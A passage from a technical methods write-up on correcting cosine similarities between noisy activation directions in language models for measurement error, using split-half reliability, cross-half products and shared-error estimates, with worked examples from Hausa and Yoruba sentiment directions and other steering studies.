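Replying to critics of the correction, Spearman (1910) reports that they had come to accept it for truly accidental errors, and adds that Yule's proof had put the formula "beyond further cavil". They now objected that two measurements of one person often differ for other reasons. Practice or fatigue changes the person between tests, so the second test measures a slightly different ability from the first.

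This objection is much weaker for language models. A model with fixed weights doesn't tire or learn between prompts, so if every prompt starts a fresh context, the order has no effect. Order does matter if the researcher asks all fifty questions in a single conversation, because the model then processes each question together with everything before it. Neighbouring questions share most of their context, so their errors are no longer independent.

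A fixed split can also fail if the last 25 questions differ in style from the first 25, because the two halves then estimate different directions. Random splits avoid this because every question is equally likely to land in either half, so the difference in style counts as noise.

Unequal noise in the two halves distorts the correction less. Suppose that $V = 1$ and that a few outlying pairs give one half an error of squared length 3, while the other half has an error of squared length 1. The agreement is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 4} = 0.354$, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.522. The true reliability is 0.5, because averaging the two halves leaves a squared error of (3 + 1)/4 = 1. If this happens to one of the two directions, the corrected cosine is about 2% too low.

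### How many dimensions are enough

The derivation divides the average inner product by the average lengths, which works well if all of these vary little from sample to sample. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, give the variance of an inner product between two noisy patterns of brain activity. For independent errors of equal variance in all $d$ coordinates, their result becomes, in the notation used here,

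$$\operatorname{Var}(a \cdot b) = \frac{V_A N_B + V_B N_A + N_A N_B}{d} .$$

If all the signals and errors have squared length 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3/4096} = 0.027$ in 4,096 dimensions and $\sqrt{3/16} = 0.43$ in 16. The average inner product is at most 1, so the approximation is excellent in 4,096 dimensions and poor in 16.

Uneven or correlated errors across coordinates don't break the correction, because the formula for the expected cosine contains only their total variance.

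They do change the spread. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam show that with correlated errors, the noise part of the variance depends on the squares of the variances along the error's principal axes. If those variances are $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$ for both estimates, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

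When all the variances are equal, this is $d$. It is only about 40 when half of the variance is spread evenly over ten of 4,096 directions and the other half over the remaining 4,086. Suppose we have two estimates of one direction that lies outside those ten, with $V = N$. If the errors are spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between the estimates averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. With the uneven errors, the average changes by only about 1%, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.09. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.5 doubles that to 0.18, so a single corrected cosine would be very unreliable even though the formula holds on average.

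Brain researchers often rescale their data so that noisy or redundant voxels count for less, and Diedrichsen and colleagues report that distances become more reliable when they do. But rescaling also changes the angle between directions. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but after halving the second coordinate their cosine is 0.6. A steering vector acts in the original coordinates, so the angle there is normally the one to report. Rescaling also requires an estimate of the full error covariance, and with fewer prompts than coordinates the researcher can't invert that estimate without first simplifying it.

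### A correction built from cross-half products

The correction so far lets noise into the cosine and then divides it out. The second form keeps it out of the averages from the start. Split both sets of prompts, so that $a_1$ and $a_2$ estimate one direction and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the other, and calculate

$$\widehat{\cos\theta} = \frac{\tfrac12\left(a_1 \cdot b_2 + a_2 \cdot b_1\right)}{\sqrt{(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)}} .$$

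Every inner product here is a *cross-half product*, meaning that it multiplies vectors from disjoint halves, whose independent errors cancel on average. The expected value of the numerator is $v_A \cdot v_B$, and those of the two products under the root are $V_A$ and $V_B$. The ratio therefore estimates $\cos\theta$, as the first form does, but it needs no Spearman-Brown step and the halves need not be equally noisy.

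The two forms are closely related. For halves of equal length, the derivation of the Spearman-Brown formula showed that

$$R_A\,\|a\|^2 = a_1 \cdot a_2 .$$

Inserting this and its counterpart for $b$ into the first form gives

$$\frac{\cos(a,b)}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\sqrt{(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)}}, \qquad a \cdot b = \tfrac14\left(a_1 \cdot b_1 + a_1 \cdot b_2 + a_2 \cdot b_1 + a_2 \cdot b_2\right).$$

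So for a single split the denominators are identical. The first form averages all four dot products between the halves of the two directions, and the second leaves out $a_1 \cdot b_1$ and $a_2 \cdot b_2$. Spearman had suggested the same alternative for test scores, and Yule's textbook gives it alongside the formula with four correlations. Spearman's version uses only $r_{x_1y_2}$ and $r_{x_2y_1}$, and takes the square root of their product instead of their mean. The mean is safer for directions, because $a_1 \cdot b_2$ and $a_2 \cdot b_1$ may have opposite signs, and their product would then have no real square root.

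Leaving out two products changes the result when the two directions share topics. Suppose both true directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and both reliabilities are 0.75, so the full estimates have a squared length of 1.33. Shared topics add 0.1 to the inner product between the full estimates. The observed cosine is then 0.9/1.33 = 0.675, and the first form corrects it to 0.9. If the researcher divides the topics the same way for both directions, $a_1$ shares no topics with $b_2$, and $a_2$ shares none with $b_1$. Both products average 0.8, so the second form gives 0.8. If she splits the two sets independently, half of the topics in $a_1$ are also in $b_2$, on average, and the second form also gives 0.9.

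She doesn't have to draw random splits for this. If pair $i$ of one set and pair $i$ of the other belong together, the average over all equal splits is

$$\overline{a_1 \cdot b_2} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \Delta_i^A \cdot \Delta_j^B ,$$

the average inner product between pairs with different numbers. The two products under the root have the same form within each set. With several pairs per topic, the topic averages again serve as the $\Delta_i$.

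Brain researchers use cross-half products to measure distances. The squared distance between two noisy activity patterns is too large on average, and is positive even if the true patterns are identical, because squaring the difference also squares the noise. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam instead take the inner product between estimates of the difference from separate scanner runs. The expected value of this "cross-validated distance" is the true squared distance. They treat estimates as independent only across runs, because the slow response of blood flow correlates the errors of different patterns within a run. A shared run is thus the counterpart of a shared topic for directions. When the direction is a difference in means, $a_1 \cdot a_2$ is exactly such a cross-validated distance between the average activations of the two sets of prompts.

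Errors that overlap in this way can produce a convincing false result. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) simulated four experimental conditions with no signal and a correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring conditions, in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. They compared the resulting distances with two models. The first predicted that condition 1 would be similar to 2 and 3 to 4, and the second predicted that 1 would be similar to 3 and 2 to 4. With ordinary distances, the first model fit better in 76.8% of the simulations, because the correlated errors made neighbouring conditions look alike. With cross-validated distances, each model fit better half the time.

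Removing the bias makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With $M$ independent parts of the data, the ordinary squared distance averages all $M^2$ products between parts, while the cross-validated distance omits the $M$ products of a part with itself. For normally distributed errors, this multiplies the noise term of the variance by $M/(M-1)$ and leaves the signal-dependent term unchanged. With a single split into halves, the noise term doubles. Averaging over all splits is equivalent to treating every prompt as its own part, so the increase is about 2% with fifty prompts. With fifteen topics as the parts, it is about 7%.

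The corrected cosine is not unbiased, because it's a ratio of unbiased estimates. At low reliability, the products under the root can also be close to zero or negative, which makes the ratio useless.

### Native Hausa against its translations

Said and colleagues give a real example of the first form. The native authors wrote their Hausa messages without seeing any English. The team also had human translators and a translation model translate a set of English messages on the same topics into Hausa. They compared the sentiment direction from native Hausa with the direction from each translation, at the layer they had chosen for native text. If the directions match, translated text can replace native text for estimating a sentiment direction in Hausa.

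In Gemma 4 E4B, with final-token activations, split-half agreement was 0.762 for the native messages and 0.633 for the machine translations. The calculation goes as follows:

$$R_A = \frac{2 \times 0.762}{1.762} = 0.865, \qquad R_C = \frac{2 \times 0.633}{1.633} = 0.775, \qquad \sqrt{R_A R_C} = 0.819 .$$

The observed cosine was 0.576, so the corrected cosine is 0.576/0.819 = 0.70. The correction reduces the angle between the directions from 55 degrees to 45. Human translation had an agreement of only 0.457, which gives a reliability of 0.627. Its ceiling is 0.737, so its observed cosine of 0.429 is corrected to 0.58.

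Said and colleagues report the observed cosines and the ceilings but no corrected cosines. Dividing one by the other for all four of their models, again at the final token, gives:

| Model | Translation | Observed cosine | Ceiling | Corrected cosine | Ceiling minus observed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Machine | 0.524 | 0.772 | 0.68 | 0.248 (0.042 to 0.454) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Human | 0.464 | 0.641 | 0.72 | 0.178 (−0.348 to 0.703) |
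| Gemma 4 E4B | Machine | 0.576 | 0.819 | 0.70 | 0.243 (0.039 to 0.447) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Human | 0.429 | 0.737 | 0.58 | 0.307 (−0.175 to 0.789) |
| Gemma 4 12B | Machine | 0.375 | 0.704 | 0.53 | 0.329 (0.063 to 0.596) |
| Gemma 4 12B | Human | 0.362 | 0.631 | 0.57 | 0.269 (−0.119 to 0.656) |
| AfroLlama V1 | Machine | 0.550 | 0.717 | 0.77 | 0.167 (0.024 to 0.310) |
| AfroLlama V1 | Human | 0.465 | 0.650 | 0.72 | 0.185 (−0.034 to 0.404) |

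By observed cosine, machine translation is closer to native writing than human translation is in all four models. After correction, machine translation is closer in two models and human translation in the other two. So at least part of the apparent advantage of machine translation comes from the lower reliability of the directions estimated from human translations.

The interval for the shortfall excludes zero in all four models for machine translation but includes it in every model for human translation. If the premises hold, sampling noise therefore doesn't fully explain the low cosines for machine translation. The interval for human translation includes zero even in E4B, where the shortfall is larger than for machine translation. In that model, the observed cosine for human translation has an interval from −0.018 to 0.877, compared with 0.389 to 0.763 for machine translation, so it must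 depend heavily on which topics are in the sample. The ceilings have narrower intervals, 0.645 to 0.829 and 0.755 to 0.883.

Dividing the ends of the cosine's interval by the ceiling gives a rough range for the corrected cosine of 0.47 to 0.93 for machine translation and −0.02 to 1.19 for human translation. These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the ceiling. Leaving out one topic at a time and recomputing the whole ratio would be a better method. The four models are also not four independent tests, because they all processed the same messages on the same fifteen topics.

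The corrected cosine also depends on which activations are used. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens in E4B, which also led them to a different layer, the observed cosines were 0.660 for machine translation and 0.616 for human translation. The ceilings were 0.727 and 0.692, so the corrected cosines are 0.91 and 0.89, and both intervals for the shortfall include zero. The corrected cosine of 0.70 therefore applies to the final token at one layer, not to sentiment in Hausa generally.

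Said and colleagues caution that the ceiling's assumptions don't necessarily hold for these activations, and that nobody has shown that the step from split-half agreement to full-sample reliability is valid for them. They simulated unequal variances, correlated errors and heavy-tailed noise (with frequent extreme values) in 16 to 1,536 dimensions, but these simulations tested the intervals for agreement and for cosines, not those for the ceiling.

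They also warn that native and translated texts share topics, so their errors may be dependent. If a topic pushes both estimates the same way, the observed cosine is too high, and the true directions are more than 45 degrees apart. The style of the three native authors, which can count as part of the native direction, may bias the result the other way. Part of the 45 degrees may then be specific to these three writers, so that other Hausa writers would be closer to the translated text. Cross-half products with the same topic split for both sets would remove the errors from shared topics, but not the influence of the authors' style.

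## Corrected cosines above one

The cosine between two directions is at most 1, but a corrected cosine can exceed 1 because it is one estimate divided by another. For human translations into Hausa, the rough range for one corrected cosine extended to 1.19. A corrected cosine above 1 is due either to chance or to a false assumption in the correction.

A corrected cosine slightly above 1 is an ordinary result when the two true directions are identical, because an unbiased estimate of their cosine then lands above 1 about half the time. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* attributes any corrected value above 1 to a violated model, and Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, takes such values as a sign that the measurement error isn't random. Both rules are too strict for a single noisy estimate.

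### Chance

Suppose the formality prompt and the steering vector have exactly the same effect, and both estimates have a reliability of 0.75, so the expected cosine is 0.75. If the researcher's prompts happen to give a cosine of 0.80, the corrected value is 1.07 even if the ceiling is exactly right. Chance can also lower the estimated ceiling. If the cosine is 0.75 but both split-half agreements are 0.5 instead of the expected 0.6, the ceiling drops to 0.67 and the corrected cosine is 1.125.

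To check whether chance could explain a corrected cosine above one, a researcher can leave out one pair or topic at a time and recompute the ceiling minus the cosine. If the 95% interval for this difference includes zero, chance is enough to explain the excess. Using the difference avoids dividing by a small number and accounts for the way the cosine and ceiling may vary together, since both come from the same prompts. More random splits won't help, because they reuse those prompts.

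Said and colleagues report such intervals for their translations from English into Hausa and Yoruba. The ceiling was defined in 29 of the comparisons with native text, and the cosine exceeded it in only two. Both were for Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, where the directions were very noisy, and chance is enough to explain them. For machine translation, the cosine was 0.296 and the ceiling 0.258, a ratio of 1.15, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.352 to 0.276. For human translation, with activations averaged over all tokens, the ratio was 1.57, but the split-half agreement of the translated messages was 0.009, so the ceiling was mostly noise, and the interval for the difference was undefined.

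Psychologists have also debated how to compute an interval for a corrected correlation. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) points out that an earlier bootstrap interval, which is based on resampling the data, treats the reliabilities as known. The range that ended at 1.19 has the same fault. In *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation*, Moss proposes starting from the joint sampling distribution of the correlation and the two reliabilities, which he treats as three independent measurements. For directions, the cosine and the two reliabilities aren't independent, so leaving out prompts and recomputing everything is simpler.

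The blog post *Correction for attenuation* criticises Charles's 2005 review of the subject for describing a confidence interval as a range of likely sample values. A range of likely sample values can extend above 1 because samples do produce such values. But a confidence interval is for the true cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so any part of the interval above 1 is impossible.

### Halves that differ more than the compared samples

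A ceiling can also be too low for reasons other than chance. The simplest is dividing by the half-sample agreement $r$ instead of the full-sample reliability, an error that rechecking the formula will reveal. A harder one to notice is a split whose halves differ in ways that the two compared samples do not.

Suppose the researcher uses two wordings of the formality request, with 25 questions for each. The first wording shifts the activations by $v + u$ and the second by $v - u$, where $v$ and $u$ are orthogonal and have squared lengths 1 and 0.5. If she splits her data by wording, the inner product between the halves is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If sampling error adds another 0.5 to the squared length of each half, each squared length is $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$, so $r = 0.5/2 = 0.25$ and $R = 0.4$.

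Now she compares two directions estimated from separate sets of fifty questions, each with equal numbers of both wordings. The $u$ terms cancel in both full estimates, leaving only a sampling error of 0.25. If the true directions are identical, the cosine between the estimates is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and dividing by 0.4 gives a corrected cosine of 2.0. If she had split each wording's questions evenly between the two halves, $r$ would have been 0.67, $R$ would have been 0.8, and the corrected cosine would have been 1.

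Either split can be right, depending on the claim, but if she splits by wording, she should also use different wordings for the two directions she compares. The error comes from using different wordings in the two halves but the same wordings for the two directions.

The preference directions of Eldagla and colleagues illustrate such a mismatch. The cosine was 0.865 between fits that shared their users, but only 0.372 between fits to separate halves of the users. An agreement of 0.372 corresponds to a full-sample reliability of 0.54. Using that as the ceiling for the 0.865 would give a corrected cosine of 1.6, although both fits estimate the same direction.

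Corrected correlations between questionnaire measures can also exceed 1. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) corrected the correlations between personality measures from 272 Taiwanese students and used them as a standard for judging language models. They estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the items of a scale correlate with each other. Five of the measures had only two items each, and four of these five had alphas between 0.30 and 0.60. If two measures had reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, any observed correlation above about 0.42 would be corrected to more than 1. Alpha is known to be unstable for two-item scales, and the questionnaire's designers intended its reliability to be judged by giving it to the same people twice. If two items cover different sides of a trait, people's answers to them will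 agree less than their answers to the same questionnaire on two occasions.

### Error that the two directions share

The reuse of prompts deserves the most attention, since it is common and can raise the cosine a great deal. For the two full estimates $a = v_A + e_A$ and $b = v_B + e_B$, the products of signal and error still vanish on average, but the product of the two errors may not:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \cdot b] = v_A \cdot v_B + T, \qquad T = \mathbb{E}[e_A \cdot e_B] = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \operatorname{Cov}(e_{A,j},\, e_{B,j}).$$

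$T$ is the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the covariance matrix between the two errors, so only covariances between errors in the same coordinate contribute. For example, if the error in one estimate's third coordinate correlates with the error in the other's fifth, the expected inner product doesn't change.

The expected squared lengths don't change either, so dividing by the ceiling gives

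$$\text{corrected cosine} \approx \cos\theta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{V_A V_B}} .$$

The second term has no upper limit, because it compares shared error with signal and the signal may be very weak. It helps to express $T$ as a correlation between the errors, $\rho_e = T/\sqrt{N_A N_B}$, which lies between −1 and 1. Since $N/V = (1-R)/R$, the formula becomes

$$\text{corrected cosine} \approx \cos\theta + \rho_e \sqrt{\frac{(1-R_A)(1-R_B)}{R_A R_B}} .$$

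When both reliabilities are 0.9, even completely shared error adds only 0.11 to the corrected cosine. It can add 0.33 when they are 0.75, and 1.5 when they are 0.4.

This lets us judge a study by its reliability alone. Braun built vectors for seven prompt styles from the same questions, and the three most similar styles had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with each other. Some of that agreement could be shared error. But at the noise levels calculated earlier for 250 pairs, the reliabilities would be around 0.99 in his most steerable datasets and 0.94 in his least steerable ones, so shared error could raise an observed cosine by about 0.01 and 0.06 respectively. That is far too little to explain why some pairs of styles have a cosine of 0.86 and others 0.07.

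A consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length, is part of $v$, so it can't push the corrected cosine above 1. This difference also doesn't shrink with more prompts, whereas $T$ falls in proportion to $1/n$ when all the samples grow together.

### Two directions with one baseline

Sharing a control average is an easy way to produce a large $T$. Return to the researcher who subtracts one neutral average to get both a formality and a politeness direction. Write $\varepsilon_F$, $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_0$ for the errors of the formal, polite and neutral averages. If neither kind of prompt has any effect, the two "directions" are pure noise:

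$$a = \varepsilon_F - \varepsilon_0, \qquad b = \varepsilon_P - \varepsilon_0 .$$

Suppose the three errors are independent, each with expected squared length $M$. In the inner product $a \cdot b$, every term averages to zero except $\varepsilon_0 \cdot \varepsilon_0$, which averages $M$. Each difference contains two errors, so its expected squared length is $2M$. The expected cosine is therefore about $M/(2M) = 0.5$.

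The cosine stays near 0.5 whether each average uses fifty prompts or fifty thousand, because the number of prompts cancels. In thousands of dimensions it will also vary little from sample to sample, unless most of the noise lies in a few directions. Compared with a chance level of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, the cosine would look like overwhelming evidence that formality and politeness are related.

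If the neutral average uses $n_0$ prompts and the others use $n$ each, all with the same variance, the expected cosine without signal is $n/(n + n_0)$:

| Neutral prompts for each formal prompt | Expected cosine with no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.10 |

Shared error can also bias the cosine downward. If she defines one direction as formal minus neutral and the other as neutral minus casual, the neutral error enters them with opposite signs. With equal noise and no signal, the expected cosine is −0.5. A real similarity between the two directions would look weaker than it is.

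The correction's effect on such a cosine depends on how she computes split-half agreement. If she splits the neutral prompts too, the halves share no error and the ceiling is right. If she subtracts the full neutral average in both halves, its error appears in both and counts as signal. With no real effect, the inner product between the halves is then $M$ and each half has a squared length of $3M$, so $r = 1/3$ and $R = 0.5$. The ceiling and the cosine are both 0.5, so the corrected cosine is 1, and the two directions would appear moderately reliable and identical even though both are only noise.

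The table applies both methods to true directions of length 1, with $M = 0.25$:

| True cosine | Observed cosine | Corrected, neutral prompts divided | Corrected, neutral average reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| No signal | 0.50 | Undefined | 1.00 |

When the neutral average is reused, the expected values never exceed 1, because the error in that average acts like a real feature of both directions. Dividing the neutral prompts makes the inflation larger but easier to see. Even then, only two of the corrected values exceed 1, and a true cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.75, which looks reasonable. A corrected cosine below 1 therefore does not prove that shared error is absent.

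### Translation into English and back

Said and colleagues also machine-translated the native Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back. The cosine between the sentiment direction from the native messages and the direction from these back-translations exceeded the ceiling in all fifteen combinations of model, language and token position.

The corrected cosines range from 1.06 to 1.78. In nine of the fifteen combinations, the 95% interval for the ceiling minus the cosine lies entirely below zero. The fifteen results aren't independent, since they all come from the same messages. Even so, chance is not a convincing explanation for excesses this large and consistent, especially when only two of the 29 comparisons with the other translations exceeded the ceiling.

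The shared sentences do explain the corrected cosines above one. A back-translated message rewords a native one, so if a native author complains about a late bus in unusually strong terms, the back-translation is also about a late bus and is probably also strongly worded. Whatever makes this pair differ from the average pair therefore pushes both estimates in much the same direction. The split-half calculation puts different topics in the two halves of each set, so it treats these peculiarities as noise. In the comparison between the sets, they appear on both sides and raise the cosine.

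The formula with $\rho_e$ shows how much sharing this would take. For each combination, we can calculate the error correlation needed if the two true directions were identical. We can also assume that the errors are shared completely and calculate the lowest true cosine that would still fit:

| Model, language and activations | Observed cosine | Ceiling | Corrected cosine | Error correlation if directions are identical | Lowest true cosine |
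|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, Hausa, final token | 0.889 | 0.814 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba, all tokens | 0.696 | 0.451 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Hausa, final token | 0.926 | 0.856 | 1.08 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa, final token | 0.785 | 0.744 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Yoruba, final token | 0.517 | 0.290 | 1.78 | 0.32 | −0.66 |
| AfroLlama V1, Hausa, final token | 0.852 | 0.734 | 1.16 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

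These figures ignore sampling error in the cosines and ceilings. Nearly the same error correlation would produce the corrected values of 1.09 and 1.54 in the first two rows. The second value is larger mainly because the Yoruba directions are less reliable, so they contain more error that can be shared.

A higher corrected cosine therefore doesn't indicate closer agreement. The true directions for Hausa in E2B must be fairly similar, whatever the error correlation is. Yoruba in the 12B model has the highest corrected cosine, but the data don't show whether its true cosine is positive. Said and colleagues don't draw these conclusions, but they warn that this comparison doesn't independently confirm the native direction.

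The cosines for the ordinary translations are mostly below the ceiling, but this doesn't rule out shared error from their common topics, because a lower true cosine and a moderate $T$ would give the same result.

### Models that read the same sample

The two estimates being compared can also come from different models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* estimates a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a place's continent. It tabulates the cosines between these directions within each model, then correlates the tables across models. A random seed determines which sentences are sampled, so two models with the same seed get the same sentences, and their estimates share sampling noise.

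The paper measured the effect by comparing the correlation for matching seeds with the correlation for different seeds. For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, matching seeds raised the correlation by 0.035, with a standard error of 0.016, which is a small increase and only about two standard errors from zero. The inflation for other pairs could be larger or smaller. The paper describes these two models as its most reliable, which would make 0.035 a cautious figure for the rest, but its reliability table ranks Llama-3.2-3B no higher than seventh of fourteen.

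This inflation concerns whole matrices of cosines, and although its size doesn't carry over to a cosine between two vectors, the remedy does. The paper uses the average over different seeds as its main result and keeps the matching seeds as a control. The corrected values for the 91 pairs of models range from 0.488 to 0.983. Adding 0.035 before correction would have raised the highest pair to about 1.02.

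### Removing shared error, and what it costs

Using separate prompts and baselines for the two directions avoids shared error, but it makes each estimate noisier when the supply of prompts is fixed. If the researcher has 50 questions, using 25 for each direction instead of all 50 for both lowers the reliabilities from 0.75 to 0.6. A true cosine of 0.8 would then appear as 0.48 instead of 0.6, and the corrected value would be less precise.

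*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. When the directions came from separate halves of the speakers, angry had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and happy had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sad was clearly distinct, since its cosine with its nearest neighbour was 0.58 lower than its cosine with itself.

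Dividing by half-sample agreements is correct here because the cosines between different emotions also come from halves. If the two half-sample estimates of the surprise direction have a cosine of about 0.60, the corrected cosines with surprise are 0.96 for angry and 0.98 for happy. These three directions may be almost the same, and a slightly different choice of speakers could easily give a value above 1.

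The paper compares cosines between the halves with cosines from all ten speakers, and attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared speaker identity. This probably overstates the shared error, because directions from five speakers are also noisier than directions from ten. A reduction of a third would lower a cosine of 0.90 with all ten speakers to 0.60 between the halves. At these levels of agreement, the smaller samples alone would lower the cosine of two nearly identical directions from about 0.75 to 0.60, which is half of that drop.

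Shared material other than speakers can have a similar effect. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to produce steering vectors. When the network's input also included the prompt that the vector would later steer, vectors for different concepts resembled each other, which the paper attributes to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. The resemblance was much weaker when the input was only the concept's description. These vectors aren't averages over a sample, so this isn't strictly shared estimation error, but it shows how much a common template can contribute to a cosine.

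Cross-half products remove shared error at a much smaller cost in precision, as long as the researcher divides the shared questions, and any shared neutral prompts, the same way for both directions. When pair $i$ of one set matches pair $i$ of the other, she can get the same result by estimating the shared error and subtracting it:

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i^A - a)\cdot(\Delta_i^B - b) .$$

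Subtracting $\hat T$ from $a \cdot b$ gives exactly the average inner product between pairs with different numbers. For unpaired prompts with one common baseline, the amount to subtract is $\hat S_0/n_0$, the estimated variance of a single neutral activation divided by the number of neutral prompts. In the earlier table with a true cosine of 0.8, the inner product is 1.05, and subtracting 0.25 restores 0.8.

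$\hat T$ also helps explain why a corrected cosine is above 1. Suppose the researcher had built the steering vector from the same fifty questions and found a cosine of 0.85 with a ceiling of 0.75, which gives a corrected cosine of 1.13. She first uses the interval for the difference to check that chance can't explain the excess. With $V = 1$ for both directions, the inner product is also 1.13. If $\hat T$ is 0.15, subtracting it from the inner product gives a corrected cosine of 0.98, and shared questions account for the excess. If $\hat T$ is close to zero, she should check how she split the data, because halves that differ too much can also give 1.13 without any shared error.

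When several pairs share a topic, each $\Delta_i$ should again be a topic average. Subtracting $\hat T$ does not remove the habits of a single author or generating model, because they appear in every part of the data.

### Cutting values off at one

Many researchers replace corrected values above 1 with 1, which is called *clipping*. Schumacker recommends it for reporting, and Hsu and colleagues clip their corrected correlations between human questionnaire scores at 1 and −1. Corrected cosines between directions can exceed these limits in the same way.

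Clipping corrected cosines at 1 discards the size of the excess. The back-translation results of 1.06 and 1.78 would both become 1, although the first is compatible with chance and the second is not. Clipping also biases averages downward. If two directions are identical and the corrected cosine varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, clipping removes only the errors above 1, so the average over many repetitions falls to 0.96.

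A more serious problem is that clipping changes only the values above one, while whatever inflated them has usually inflated nearby values too. Hsu and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate the correlations between personality measures. They used regression to compare the models' correlations with the corrected human ones, where a slope above 1 means exaggeration. The average slope for models with at least 7 billion parameters was 0.79 with all sixteen measures, including the two-item scales with low alphas, but 1.30 with only the five measures whose alpha was at least 0.80. The understated reliabilities had made the corrected human correlations too large, which reversed the conclusion even though the impossible values had been clipped.

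Clipping intervals loses information in the same way. Said and colleagues clip the interval for the ceiling to between 0 and 1. For back-translated Yoruba in Gemma 4 E4B, with activations averaged over all tokens, the clipped interval runs from 0.000 to 1.000. The corrected cosine there is 1.63, but the ceiling could be almost anything, and the clipped interval doesn't show how far the original interval extended past 0 and 1.

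Some calculations, such as converting a cosine into an angle, require a value no greater than 1. The researcher can then clip the corrected cosine to 1 for that step only, and report the unclipped value with its interval and the raw cosine. Otherwise readers may take the clipped value as evidence that the two directions are the same. Schumacker's guide quotes the statistician Karl Jöreskog's view that a corrected coefficient near 1 leads the experimenter to conclude that two tests measure the same trait. A back-translation result of 1.78 would seem to meet that standard if it were clipped to 1.

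## Low reliability: when the correction becomes unstable

Dividing a cosine by its noise ceiling carries any error in the ceiling into the corrected cosine. The effect is small when both directions are reliable, but when one has a split-half agreement near zero, a modest error in that agreement can triple the corrected cosine, and a slightly larger error can make it undefined.

### From an error in agreement to an error in the corrected cosine

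The agreement $r$ of one direction enters the corrected cosine only through the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt R} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2r}} .$$

The logarithm of this factor has the derivative $-1/(2r(1+r))$ with respect to $r$. If the error in $r$ is small, one direction therefore contributes a relative standard error of about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(r)}{2r(1+r)} .$$

The minus sign in the derivative means that an agreement that is too low makes the corrected cosine too high.

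The intervals that Said and colleagues report for their native messages show how much this matters. With fifteen topics, half the width of a 95% interval is 2.145 standard errors, a multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the half-width is 0.086 and the standard error is 0.040, so the relative error is 0.040/(2 × 0.762 × 1.762), or 1.5%. The same calculation for other final-token results gives:

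| Direction | $r$ (95% interval) | SE of $r$ | Relative error | Factor at upper end of interval | Factor at estimate | Factor at lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, E4B | 0.870 (0.827 to 0.914) | 0.020 | 0.6% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Hausa, E4B | 0.762 (0.676 to 0.848) | 0.040 | 1.5% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Hausa, 12B | 0.598 (0.462 to 0.734) | 0.063 | 3.3% | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
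| Yoruba, E4B | 0.399 (0.207 to 0.591) | 0.090 | 8% | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.71 |
| Yoruba, 12B | 0.185 (0.008 to 0.361) | 0.082 | 19% | 1.37 | 1.79 | 7.94 |
| Yoruba, E2B | 0.101 (−0.100 to 0.302) | 0.094 | 42% | 1.47 | 2.33 | Undefined |

The standard error for Yoruba in E2B is only 2.3 times the one for Hausa in E4B. Most of the increase from 1.5% to 42% comes from the denominator, which is twelve times smaller.

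The approximation fails in the last row. The relative error of 42% implies a factor between 1.35 and 3.32 within one standard error, but recomputing the factor with $r$ one standard error higher and lower gives 1.75 and 8.3. At two standard errors below the estimate, $r$ is negative.

The observed cosine also contributes error. If its error is independent of the ceiling's, the squares of the relative errors add. For machine translation into Hausa in E4B, the relative standard error is 15% for the cosine and under 4% for the ceiling, which combine to 16%. Including the ceiling's error changes the earlier rough range for that corrected cosine from 0.47–0.93 to 0.47–0.94. For machine translation into Yoruba in the 12B model, the relative error is 12% for the cosine and 17% for the ceiling, so the ceiling is the larger source of uncertainty.

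### How far agreement scatters when there is no signal

If a contrast has no effect on the activations, the expected agreement is zero, but any particular set of prompts will give some other value. Let $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$ be the variances of a half-sample estimate along the principal axes of its error. The inner product of two halves then has a variance of $\sum_j \lambda_j^2$, and each squared length is about $\sum_j \lambda_j$. The cosine for one split therefore has a standard deviation of about

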